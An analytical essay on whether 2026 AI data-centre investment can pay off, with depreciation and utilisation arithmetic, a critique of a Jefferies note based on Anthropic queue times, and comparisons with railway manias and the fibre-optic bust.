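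Even if Omdia is right that model sizes are levelling off, demand for data centres could still grow, because agents have sharply increased the number of tokens used. Omdia attributes the slowdown in model size to agents, which get better results by using tools than by being larger. It expects data centres to need nearly as many ordinary processors as graphics processors, and it finds that older graphics processors keep their value because they are a cheap way to run small and midsized models. On that account, small models are a source of demand for data centres.

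Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, gives a better reason for doubt in *Ways to think about token pricing*. He argues that the shortage in the first half of 2026 came from one use, software development, where AI suddenly became good enough to sell. A trillion dollars or more of new data-centre investment is coming, and models keep getting more efficient. If no other profession adopts agents as programmers have, demand could level off just as the new buildings open. The evidence of a shortage can't rule this out, because nearly all of it comes from laboratories that sell coding agents.

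### How much work can leave

Demand for data centres is still growth in total use multiplied by the share that stays in data centres, but both have to be measured in computing rather than in requests or tokens. The share must also cover training and research. If serving models to users takes 40% of data-centre computing and half of that serving moves to devices, 80% of the computing stays in data centres. If serving takes 60% and half of it moves, 70% stays.

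Starting from a position in which nearly all AI computing is central, demand for data centres becomes this multiple of its present level:

| Growth in total use | 90% stays central | 60% stays central | 30% stays central |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5-fold | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Demand shrinks in only one of the nine cases. But capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year, which is enough to leave some of it unused in six of the nine.

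Total AI use and the share of it that runs in data centres are not independent, because a model on a laptop costs almost nothing extra to use and may create work that nobody would have sent to a data centre. If central computing stays the same while people add five times as much on their own machines, total use grows sixfold and the data centres' share falls to 17%, but they lose no work. A survey showing that most AI work runs on devices would therefore not prove that data-centre builders had lost customers.

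To fill new capacity, the share of AI work that stays in data centres must be at least the growth in capacity divided by the growth in computing use. If capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year and use grows tenfold, 34% of the work must stay and about two thirds could move elsewhere. If tokens grow tenfold but each needs a third of the computing, use grows only 3.3-fold, and data centres would have a little spare capacity even if no work moved to laptops.

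## What the investment must earn, and who loses if it does not

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. To earn back their investment, they have to sell most of the new capacity, at a high enough price, before the servers wear out or become obsolete.

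### The scale of the spending

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares what the companies told investors to expect for 2026 in January and in October:

| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

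Microsoft cut its July forecast of $175 billion by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so the cut isn't a sign of weaker demand. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, close to the $990 billion in the Jefferies note.

Some of this money isn't for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent. But the spending is using up most of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

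The companies have also committed to spending in later years. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of such commitments at these four and Oracle, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for orders of equipment, energy and other items. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

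The count includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon and consumer hardware at Meta. It leaves out existing debts and leases, according to IT Home's *AI infrastructure sets off an arms race* (2026), a Chinese account of the same figures. Adding the count to the capital-spending forecasts would double-count some money, because many of the orders will become capital spending when the equipment arrives. The total also looks more immediate than it is because the leases run for many years. Spread evenly over 20 years, $1.3 trillion of leases would cost $65 billion a year, less than a tenth of the four companies' capital spending in 2026.

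### What $100 billion of building has to earn

A company divides the price of a server by the number of years it expects to use the server, and subtracts that amount from its profit each year. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion, of which $60 billion goes on servers that last 5 years and $40 billion on buildings and power supply that last 20. Depreciation is $12 billion a year on the servers and $2 billion on the rest, or $14 billion in total. Investors also want a return, because they could have put their money elsewhere. A return of 10% a year on the original cost adds $10 billion. The company therefore needs to earn $24 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff.

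The result depends heavily on how long the servers last:

| Life of servers | Depreciation per year | Needed per year, with 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| 5 years | $14 billion | $24 billion |
| 6 years | $12 billion | $22 billion |

Alphabet depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years. These made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. The rest went on data centres, which it depreciates over 7 to 40 years.

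The $24 billion is slightly too high as a yearly average, because the company recovers some of its money each year and then needs a return only on the rest. Equal payments that repaid the servers over 5 years and the buildings over 20, with 10% interest, would come to $20.5 billion a year.

This cost stays almost the same even when customers stay away. If the $100 billion pays for 2 million processors (a round number for illustration), they can supply about 17.5 billion processor-hours a year. If the company sells all of those hours, it needs to earn $1.37 per hour, before electricity and staff. If it sells only 70% of them, it needs $1.96 per hour, or 43% more.

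A company with competitors usually can't raise its price because it has empty servers. The last column shows its return if the price stays at $1.37:

| Capacity sold | Price needed for a 10% return | Return at $1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.37 | 10% |
| 85% | $1.61 | 6.4% |
| 70% | $1.96 | 2.8% |
| 58% | $2.35 | 0% |
| 50% | $2.74 | −2% |

A data centre that sells 70% of its capacity still covers its depreciation, but it is a bad investment. If its owner borrowed most of the money at more than 4% interest, it may also earn too little to pay the lenders.

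### How that compares with AI revenue

At the same 24% a year, the four companies' capital spending in 2025 and 2026, about $1.14 trillion, has to bring in about $274 billion a year. Another $990 billion in 2027 would raise that to about $511 billion. These figures are upper estimates of what AI must earn, because part of the spending is for things other than AI.

Revenue is harder to add up because AI companies are among each other's biggest customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $58 on computing and infrastructure for every $100 it received. When Anthropic rents that computing from a cloud company, the cloud company records the payment as revenue too. Adding the two companies' revenues would count $100 from customers as up to $158.

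Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. A figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI had circulated a few weeks earlier. It was higher because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's revenue to compare the two. Without that adjustment, the two laboratories together take in about $118 billion a year.

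Data-centre owners get only what the laboratories spend on computing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year, and OpenAI's president put his company's spending at $50 billion for 2026. Not all of that $90 billion goes to the four hyperscalers, but even if it did, it would cover only about a third of the $274 billion. The rest has to come from other cloud customers and from the hyperscalers' own products, such as search, advertising and office software.

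The shortfall is less alarming than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so there are many other users. Much of the equipment the companies paid for in 2026 has also had little time to earn anything. The two laboratories' computing bills would reach $360 billion if they doubled in each of the next two years. But the investment doesn't pay at today's revenue, so its success depends on future growth.

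Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Even if Anthropic spent the full $33 billion on Amazon's cloud, that would cover only 30% of the minimum, and the rest would have to come from its customers or other investors.

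### Why small models alone do not strand a data centre

A stranded asset is one that earns too little over its life to repay its cost. A data centre doesn't become stranded just because its customers switch to small models, since the same servers can run those too.

Suppose a server earns $3 an hour by writing a million tokens with a large model. With a small model that needs a tenth of the computing, it can write 10 million tokens an hour, so the owner can charge 30 cents per million and still earn $3. But the owner has to find buyers for ten times as many tokens. If customers want only five times as many, the server is idle half the time. If competition pushes the price down to 15 cents, the server earns only $1.50 an hour even when it is busy all the time.

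Cheaper models can help an owner whose product would otherwise lose money. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026, and told investors it takes a lot of computing to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will let the product become profitable once its revenue has grown. Such a company wants its models to need less computing, even while it buys more servers.

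### Three ways to lose the money

#### Work moves to devices

When people run models on their own machines, data centres lose that work. Demand from other uses then has to grow enough to fill the capacity. If it doesn't, owners lose most on specialised AI servers, because these have few uses outside AI and depreciate within a few years. Owners can use some of them for training and research, but only if somebody pays for that work.

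Buildings do better if they have a good power connection and suit ordinary cloud computing. A remote site built for one AI customer might find no other tenant. Makers of memory and processors for personal machines would gain from such a shift, and so would people who already own a capable computer.

#### Prices fall faster than use grows

Data centres can lose money even when they sell every processor-hour. In the $100 billion example, a 30% cut in the hourly price reduces revenue from $24 billion to $16.8 billion, as would leaving 30% of the hours unsold.

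The price of computing matters here, not the price of a token. An owner can charge less per token and still earn as much per hour if each server produces more tokens and customers buy them all, though the short-run estimates of demand leave it uncertain whether customers would.

If cheap Chinese models forced the industry-wide "reset" that Jefferies raised in October, the servers and buildings would be as useful as before but would sell for less. An owner with a long lease at a fixed rent would be protected as long as its tenant could pay. Businesses that use AI would gain from the lower prices.

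#### Newer chips make old ones uneconomic

A customer won't pay $1.37 for an hour on an old processor if a new one does the same work for half as much. Suppose computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues used, and rents for old processors fall to match. A processor that earns $1.37 an hour in its first year then earns $1.05 in its second and 48 cents in its fifth. Even if it is always in use, its owner collects 63% of what a constant rent would have brought in over five years, the same loss of revenue as leaving more than a third of the servers idle at that constant rent.

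Few owners would switch such a processor off. If it uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs 12 cents an hour to power. It is worth running if it earns 48 cents an hour, although it will never repay its purchase price at that rate. If the site has no spare power, the owner may do better to replace it with a newer chip that earns more from the same electricity.

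Buildings and power connections keep their value in this case because the new chips still need space and power, although they may need stronger cooling. Small models also reduce the loss by giving older processors work, as Omdia found, though the shortage of new processors probably helped the old ones keep their value in 2026.

An outsider can tell these cases apart by looking at use and rents together:

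| Cause of loss | Use of central servers | Rent per processor-hour | What keeps most value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work moves to devices | Falls | Falls | Adaptable buildings with good power connections |
| Prices fall faster than use grows | Stays high | Falls for old and new chips | Fixed-rent leases with sound tenants |
| Newer chips | Stays high | Falls mainly for old chips | Buildings and power connections |

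### The Jefferies evidence from Anthropic's queues

Jefferies' September 2026 note is about the first of these, work moving to devices. According to Li Jia, its evidence that servers were emptying came from the firm Swerve Research Technologies. Swerve tracked how long requests waited in Anthropic's queues, built a "congestion index" from the results, and concluded from it that Anthropic's servers were 26% less heavily used in September than at their peak in January and February.

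The note accepts that the index doesn't translate directly into revenue. It argues that if use keeps falling, some capacity may become idle and some data centres could then become stranded assets.

Waiting times do say something about how busy a server is. In the simplest textbook case, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average wait is:

Wait = time to answer one request × *u* / (1 − *u*)

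Here *u* is utilisation, the share of the time that the server is busy. At 90% utilisation, a request waits nine times as long as it takes to answer. If utilisation falls by 26%, to about 67%, the wait falls to twice the time it takes to answer. Waits are very sensitive to utilisation when servers are busy almost all the time, so a careful observer could detect even a small change in utilisation from the waits.

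But when ten servers share one queue and each is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only two thirds of the time it takes to answer a request, compared with nine times for a single server. A company can therefore shorten its queues by adding servers while keeping each one just as busy. Better software, limits on each customer's use, and moving work to quieter hours would also shorten them.

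Anthropic was adding servers quickly. It took over the Colossus 1 data centre after the peak that the index uses as its starting point. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on Anthropic's data centres, gives its capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026. Even if utilisation did fall by 26%, total use could have risen:

Change in use = change in capacity × change in utilisation

If capacity doubled between February and September, use rose by 48%, because 2 × 0.74 is 1.48. Use fell only if capacity grew by less than about 35%.

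The starting point is also unusual. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic grew 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026, and that demand strained its systems at peak hours. Queues at such a time suggest too few servers, so almost any increase in capacity would shorten them and look like a decline in demand.

Other evidence from the same months suggests that computing was still scarce. In September Anthropic and OpenAI were looking at sites as small as 20 to 30 megawatts because larger ones were hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic and OpenAI have switched to renting small AI data centres* (2026), citing CNBC. In late October Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Jefferies itself had estimated earlier in the year that builders delivered 8.9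 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 against demand for nearly 21.1, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*.

The Jefferies note's only other evidence is that Meta was reportedly negotiating in July to rent Anthropic up to $10 billion of computing over two years. Jefferies takes this as a sign that big companies are looking for outsiders to fill their servers. That may be true of Meta, but a deal this large also requires Anthropic to want more computing, which fits badly with the idea that its servers were emptying.

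The queues are not evidence for the Jefferies forecast, because they would probably have become shorter in 2026 whether or not any work moved to devices. The forecast could still be right. Figures for Anthropic's total computing use and capacity would be better evidence, as would a sustained fall in the rent for new processors across several suppliers.

### Who carries the risk

A lease shifts the loss on an empty data centre from the owner to the tenant, as long as the tenant can pay. If the tenant fails, the owner bears the loss, and if the owner also fails, the lenders do.

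#### Hyperscalers

Cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The biggest can absorb large losses because they earn money from other businesses, but their shareholders could still do badly. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, as investors worried about slower growth in search.

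The companies face different risks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Amazon's AI business mainly sells tokens, while other cloud providers focus on renting out capacity on multi-year leases. A fall in token prices therefore hurts Amazon quickly, while a company with long leases depends more on whether its customers stay in business.

Those tenants are few. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts for AI computing and puts the two laboratories' share at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI owes about $300 billion of this to Oracle, and it also accounts for most of Microsoft's roughly $300 billion. The total is rough because it is one website's count and includes the maximum value of some contracts, but nobody disputes that suppliers depend heavily on these two customers.

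Oracle has less spare profit than the other four to cover a default. It expects its free cash flow to be positive again in 2028. It also plans to have suppliers and customers provide more of the upfront money for its projects, which would move some of the risk to them.

#### Specialist cloud companies

CoreWeave and Nebius mainly rent out AI processors and have no search engine or online shop to fall back on. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue in the quarter to September 2026, and Nebius's provided 33%. If a company with the costs in the $100 billion example lost a customer that provided 30% of its revenue, without replacing it, its return would fall from 10% to 2.8%. If it had borrowed 70% of the original cost at 9%, its annual interest would be 6.3% of that cost, so it would be losing money.

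Some newer suppliers have customer commitments that far exceed their current revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the British company Nscale has a commitment from a laboratory worth 3,133 times Nscale's yearly revenue. Such a company must borrow and build before its customer pays for most of the capacity. On 8 October, the day of the report on OpenAI's lower revenue figure, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6%. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the timing doesn't prove the report caused the falls.

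#### Laboratories

AI laboratories rent their servers under long contracts, but their customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left after paying for computing and infrastructure. If its revenue had been 30% lower and those costs had stayed the same, it would have had $2 billion left, 72% less.

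Anthropic's commitments come to at least $389.9 billion, but it could get out of some of its contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that another $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or comes with rights to terminate. The Jefferies note treats a $45 billion, three-year contract with SpaceX as a cost Anthropic might struggle to pay, but either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, with the first notice possible in January 2027. SpaceX could therefore lose its tenant within months if small models took Anthropic's customers. It could also end the agreements itself, which would leave Anthropic short of computing if computing stayed scarce.

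Much of the rest is harder to cancel. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, including later ones, as non-cancellable, although Anthropic can end the largest one if the supplier seriously breaks its terms. OpenAI hasn't published the cancellation terms for most of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much risk it could pass back to Oracle and Microsoft.

#### Lenders

Borrowing pays for a growing share of the building. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts their total debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That total covers six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4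 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). It is not a forecast of losses, and it overlaps with Bloomberg's $3 trillion.

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear among the hyperscalers' own debts. A separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle, borrows money to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler promises to rent it or guarantees part of the debt. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Its share of the cost is $8.2 billion, and other investors and lenders have to provide the remaining $32.8 billion. Their risk of loss depends on how long Meta must pay rent and what the buildings are worth if it leaves.

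The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls this kind of financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that trouble in one place has become more likely to spread. If investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue, a laboratory might be unable to raise money, its cloud supplier could lose a customer, and the fund that lent to the supplier might have to sell other investments to cover its losses. The Bank also warns that investors who lose money on AI shares could sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for people with no stake in AI.

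## What railway overbuilding does and does not show

Railway investors lost heavily in Britain in the late 1840s and in the United States after 1873 and 1893, yet people went on using the railways for generations. In the argument about data centres, some take the losses as a warning about AI, while others reply that society still benefited from the tracks.

### Britain's Railway Mania

Private investors paid for almost all of Britain's railways, but each company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Only about 2,000 miles were open when the boom began. In August 1846 an MP told the House of Commons, as recorded in Hansard, that the lines approved in the last two sessions would cost £210 million. That was 36% of Britain's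 yearly output.

Companies abandoned or postponed many of these lines, but they still spent £44 million in 1847, which was 7.3% of GDP and half of all investment in the country. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites a slightly lower estimate of 6.7% of GDP.

Share prices began to fall well before spending did. Odlyzko's index fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Dividends kept rising until 1847, when they reached 7.0% of shareholders' paid-in capital, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. Campbell and Turner tracked dividends to 1870 and found that they never came near 7% again.

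Investors who had bought early roughly broke even. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, calculated that the railways already running in 1843 returned about 7% in total, including dividends, over the eight years to 1850, compared with 57% for other large companies. Anyone who bought at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44% by the end of 1850.

#### Why the lines paid so little

Odlyzko's averages show why returns fell short of forecasts. Promoters officially forecast a yearly profit of about 7% of the capital. For example, a line expected to cost £100 might be forecast to take £11.67 a year in fares and freight charges and spend 40% of that on running the trains, leaving £7. In practice, construction cost about 50% more than forecast, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running the trains used up half of revenue. With revenue 35% below forecast, the same line would cost £150, take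 in about £7.58 a year and keep £3.79, a return of 2.5%.

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that the crash happened because companies had built too much expensive track that earned too little. Many writers blame fraud like that of George Hudson, the "Railway King", who controlled several of the largest companies and paid some dividends out of newly raised capital. Odlyzko argues that false accounts only hid the poor results for a while.

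Some of the new track duplicated the old. Campbell and Turner checked whether passengers could have avoided each stretch of line in the 1843 timetable by taking another rail route. The share of these stretches with no alternative fell from 67% in 1843 to 18% by 1850. Other new lines went to places with fewer people.

Passenger numbers grew almost as fast as the railway network. Between 1843 and 1850, track mileage grew by 205%, passenger numbers by 180% and passenger revenue by 109%. Passengers per mile of track therefore fell by only 8%, while passenger revenue per mile fell by 31%. Part of the difference came from competition on fares and part from the growth of cheap third-class travel. Data-centre owners could likewise earn less per unit of capacity if prices fell, even if use held up.

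Each company may still have been right to expand. Campbell and Turner found that companies with more track earned higher returns in 1850, and that companies that had not expanded would have lost more traffic to rivals. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if none expanded, but each does better by expanding.

The railway investors were not mostly amateurs, either. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that merchants supplied 31% of the capital promised to new lines, while clergymen and women together supplied only 1.2%. The presence of experienced investors in AI is therefore little reassurance against overbuilding.

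#### Right about railways, wrong about the date

To justify what they were building, investors needed railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s. It reached £15 million in 1852 and was still only around £52 million a year in the early 1870s. By 1905 it was £109 million, including Ireland. The investors were right that railways would become an enormous business, but the revenue came decades later than they needed it.

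Their mistake was understandable, because an earlier boom in the 1830s was also wildly speculative and still paid investors who held on, as Odlyzko (2010) describes in *This time is different*. The forecasting methods that had worked for that boom failed in the 1840s. Investors also lost money in a third boom in 1864–67, according to the UK Parliament website.

### The American crashes of 1873 and 1893

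American railroads relied much more on debt. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that bonds supplied more than three quarters of the money for construction. A company can cut its dividend in a bad year, but it has to pay interest on its bonds or default.

The railroad network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, and spending peaked at nearly 5% of GDP. Much of the new track duplicated existing lines or ran through thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

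Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the United States, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million, and workers had laid less than a third of the track. He began lending the railroad money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their money at any time. On 18 September the big New York banks stopped lending to him and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had nearly stopped.

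Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back by about five years. Building then resumed on a larger scale, and companies added about 100,000 miles between 1878 and 1896, according to Wikipedia's *Panic of 1893*.

The second crash also began with a railroad, the Philadelphia and Reading, which went into receivership on 20 February 1893, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2019). A court appoints a receiver to run a company that can't pay its debts, so the trains usually kept running. By December receivers were running 24% of the country's railroad mileage, according to the business weekly Bradstreet's. That was about 42,000 miles, more than Britain ever built. Companies with about a third of the mileage went through bankruptcy between 1893 and 1897, according to EBSCO's *Panic of 1893*, which attributes the failures to fixed interest payments, falling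 prices and overextended lines.

The wider economy also shrank, by about 4% in 1893 and 6% in 1894, and output per person didn't pass its 1892 level until 1899, according to *The Depression of 1893*. Railroads were only one of the causes.

Bankruptcy cut the companies' debts, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged many of the weakened lines into a few large systems. Freight traffic recovered before output per person did. According to Interstate Commerce Commission figures, traffic was back above its 1893 level by 1896 and about 50% above it by 1900.

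### Three things called overbuilding

People use "overbuilding" to mean that investors lost money, that capacity exceeded demand for a time, or that a network was useless. In railway history, the first two were common and the third was very rare.

| Boom | Investors' losses | Too much capacity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1840s | Shares fell 64% by 1849. Dividends had not recovered by 1870 | Revenue per mile was below its 1845 level until 1856 | Passenger numbers nearly tripled between 1843 and 1850 |
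| United States, to 1873 | A third of bonds were in default by 1875 | Building stalled for about five years | Companies added 100,000 miles between 1878 and 1896 |
| United States, to 1893 | Companies with a third of the mileage went bankrupt by 1897 | Freight was below its 1893 level until 1896 | Freight was half as high again by 1900 |

Revenue per mile is only a rough guide to unused capacity, because fares changed too. The date when British revenue per mile recovered is also uncertain. Odlyzko's 2012 paper puts the 1845 figure nearly 40% higher than his earlier study did, and measured against that higher figure, revenue per mile still hadn't recovered by 1860.

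People travelled more by rail and paid lower fares while dividends were collapsing, and the low fares were one reason for the collapse. The railways' usefulness to the public therefore doesn't show that they were a good investment.

### The warning and the reply

Ahamed's warning, published in June 2026, is mainly about finance. Until recently, he writes, investors were reassured that rich technology companies were paying for AI out of profits. Competition has since pushed even those companies into borrowing. Each may know that the industry is building too much, but believes the prize for winning is enormous. He thinks one failure, perhaps of an AI start-up that runs out of money, could frighten investors as Cooke's did. He also worried that war in the Middle East would make capital scarce, but the hyperscalers have since borrowed more.

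The reply is that the public benefits even if investors don't. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to others, chiefly consumers. If AI is similar, it could be a terrible investment and still make most people better off. Orennia, an energy-data company, points out that Britain's railways supported decades of growth after their shareholders lost money.

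Even so, Britain was left with a longer and more expensive network than it needed. By 1914 it had about 20,000 miles of railway. The economist Mark Casson designed a 13,000-mile network that would have provided equivalent service and cost about 25% less to build. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, puts the saving at around 15% of a year's GDP. He doubts that government planning in the 1840s would have achieved it, because planners then wanted straight lines between big cities, while most of the traffic turned out to be local.

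### How well the comparison fits AI

| | Britain, 1840s | United States, 1870s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spending as a share of GDP | About 7% | Nearly 5% | 2–3% so far |
| Life of the main assets | Decades | Decades | About 5 years for servers, longer for buildings |
| Main source of money | Shares | Bonds | Profits, with growing debt |
| Government support | Power to force land sales | Land grants and loans | Little direct funding |
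| Use of surplus capacity | Only along the route | Only along the route | By almost any connected customer |

#### Spending and revenue

Ahamed puts AI investment at 2–3% of GDP, well below the railway peaks. But investment can be a small share of the economy and still exceed what customers will pay for, so revenue is a better comparison than GDP.

In 1847 British railway companies spent about five times their yearly revenue on construction. The big four hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 is about six times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison makes AI spending look worse than it is, because the hyperscalers also build for many other customers.

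AI compares much better with the railways on revenue growth. British railway revenue rose about 14% a year between 1845 and 1852, while OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. If growth continues at anything like that rate, AI companies could reach in two or three years the revenue that railway investors waited decades for. This difference supports the case for building data centres, provided that the growth lasts until the new capacity opens.

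#### How long the assets last

A railway company that survived a bad decade still had a railway. A data-centre owner would have to buy most of its equipment again.

In the $100 billion example, the servers' accounting value is zero after 5 years, and the buildings and power supply are worth $30 billion. After 11 years, the time British railway revenue per mile took to recover on the more favourable figures, $18 billion is left. Some servers will stay useful for longer, but an investor can't count on demand arriving late.

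An AI bust would therefore leave society with much less. Power connections and buildings are the closest equivalent to railway tracks. Trained models might be another, because they don't wear out and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after its developer fails. A bust could leave behind many small models that people run on their own machines.

#### Duplicate routes

Few data centres will be useless in the way that a railway through empty country was, because computing is far less tied to its location. A second railway between two towns is of no use to a third town, but a server in Texas can answer a request from Ohio, so an owner who loses one customer can look for another almost anywhere.

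But the same flexibility leaves owners with less protection from competition. In 1850 a British passenger travelling less than ten miles would typically have had to go about ten times as far to avoid the direct line, so the railway still had a near-monopoly on short trips. For journeys of more than 100 miles, the detour added only about 11% to the distance. Most data centres face the kind of competition that railways faced on long journeys. A surplus in one place can push prices down everywhere, except where customers need very fast replies or the law requires data to stay in the country.

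#### Debt and government support

The historian William Quinn told Harford that a bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. Britain still had a severe financial panic in 1847, which many people at the time blamed partly on the railways' demand for money. The railways affected banks even though the banks weren't in the railway business.

Debt made the American railroads fragile from the start. In an interview for Thompson (2025), *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, the historian Richard White says companies issued bonds against their track, equipment, land and even future profits. They often received only $75 or $80 for a $100 bond. A company that sold a $100 bond at 6% interest for $75 paid 8% a year on the money it received, and still had to repay the full $100.

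The largest AI builders can bear more debt than those railroads could, so the comparison fits specialist cloud companies much better.

Congress supported the first transcontinental railroads with land and loans to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. White argues that this let private companies profit while the government bore the risk. AI companies are mostly using their own and borrowed money, so fewer of their projects exist only because of a subsidy, and their lenders can't assume a government will repay them.

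### Did anything replace the railways?

No rival technology caused the crashes of the 1840s, 1873 or 1893. Railways had no serious competitor on land until motor vehicles became common, and Britain's network kept growing until the early 1920s, more than 70 years after the Mania. Buses and lorries took much of its traffic over the following decades, and Britain closed about a third of its lines in the 1960s. The crashes are therefore good evidence that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds, but not evidence of what happens if work moves from data centres to laptops.

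Canals are a closer match. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) says that railways made canals redundant within a few decades, and suggests that the same could happen to today's language models. But railways replaced canals by being faster, whereas a laptop is usually slower than a data centre.

Cars may be the better comparison for local AI. A car is idle most of the day and often costs more per trip than a train, but people bought cars because they could leave when they wanted. Owners of personal computers might similarly accept a higher cost per answer than on a shared server in return for privacy or freedom from a provider's limits.

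A new technology can also increase demand for the one it seems likely to replace. Odlyzko relates that British railways increased the need for horses, which carried goods to and from stations and moved wagons in the yards. Early supporters and opponents of the railways had both expected fewer horses. Horses lost their work only later, to motor vehicles. Small models could similarly increase demand for data centres if they make AI so common that people have more hard jobs to send to large models.

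### Fibre-optic cable

Odlyzko estimates that telecommunications companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Executives at WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's main network, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

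Network capacity grew faster than the amount of cable. Engineers learned to send many colours of light through one strand of glass, each carrying a separate stream of data. A strand that carried 2.5 gigabits a second on one colour could carry 800 on 80 colours at 10 gigabits each, 320 times as much. Companies had to change only the equipment at the ends and along the route. Prices collapsed, and WorldCom and another big network owner, Global Crossing, both went bankrupt in 2002. Traffic later filled much of the spare capacity, which benefited those who had bought it cheaply.

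The closest precedent for small models running *inside* data centres is better equipment that let existing cables carry more data. Small models let an existing server produce more tokens, so its owner, like a cable's owner, can end up with too much capacity without having built anything new.

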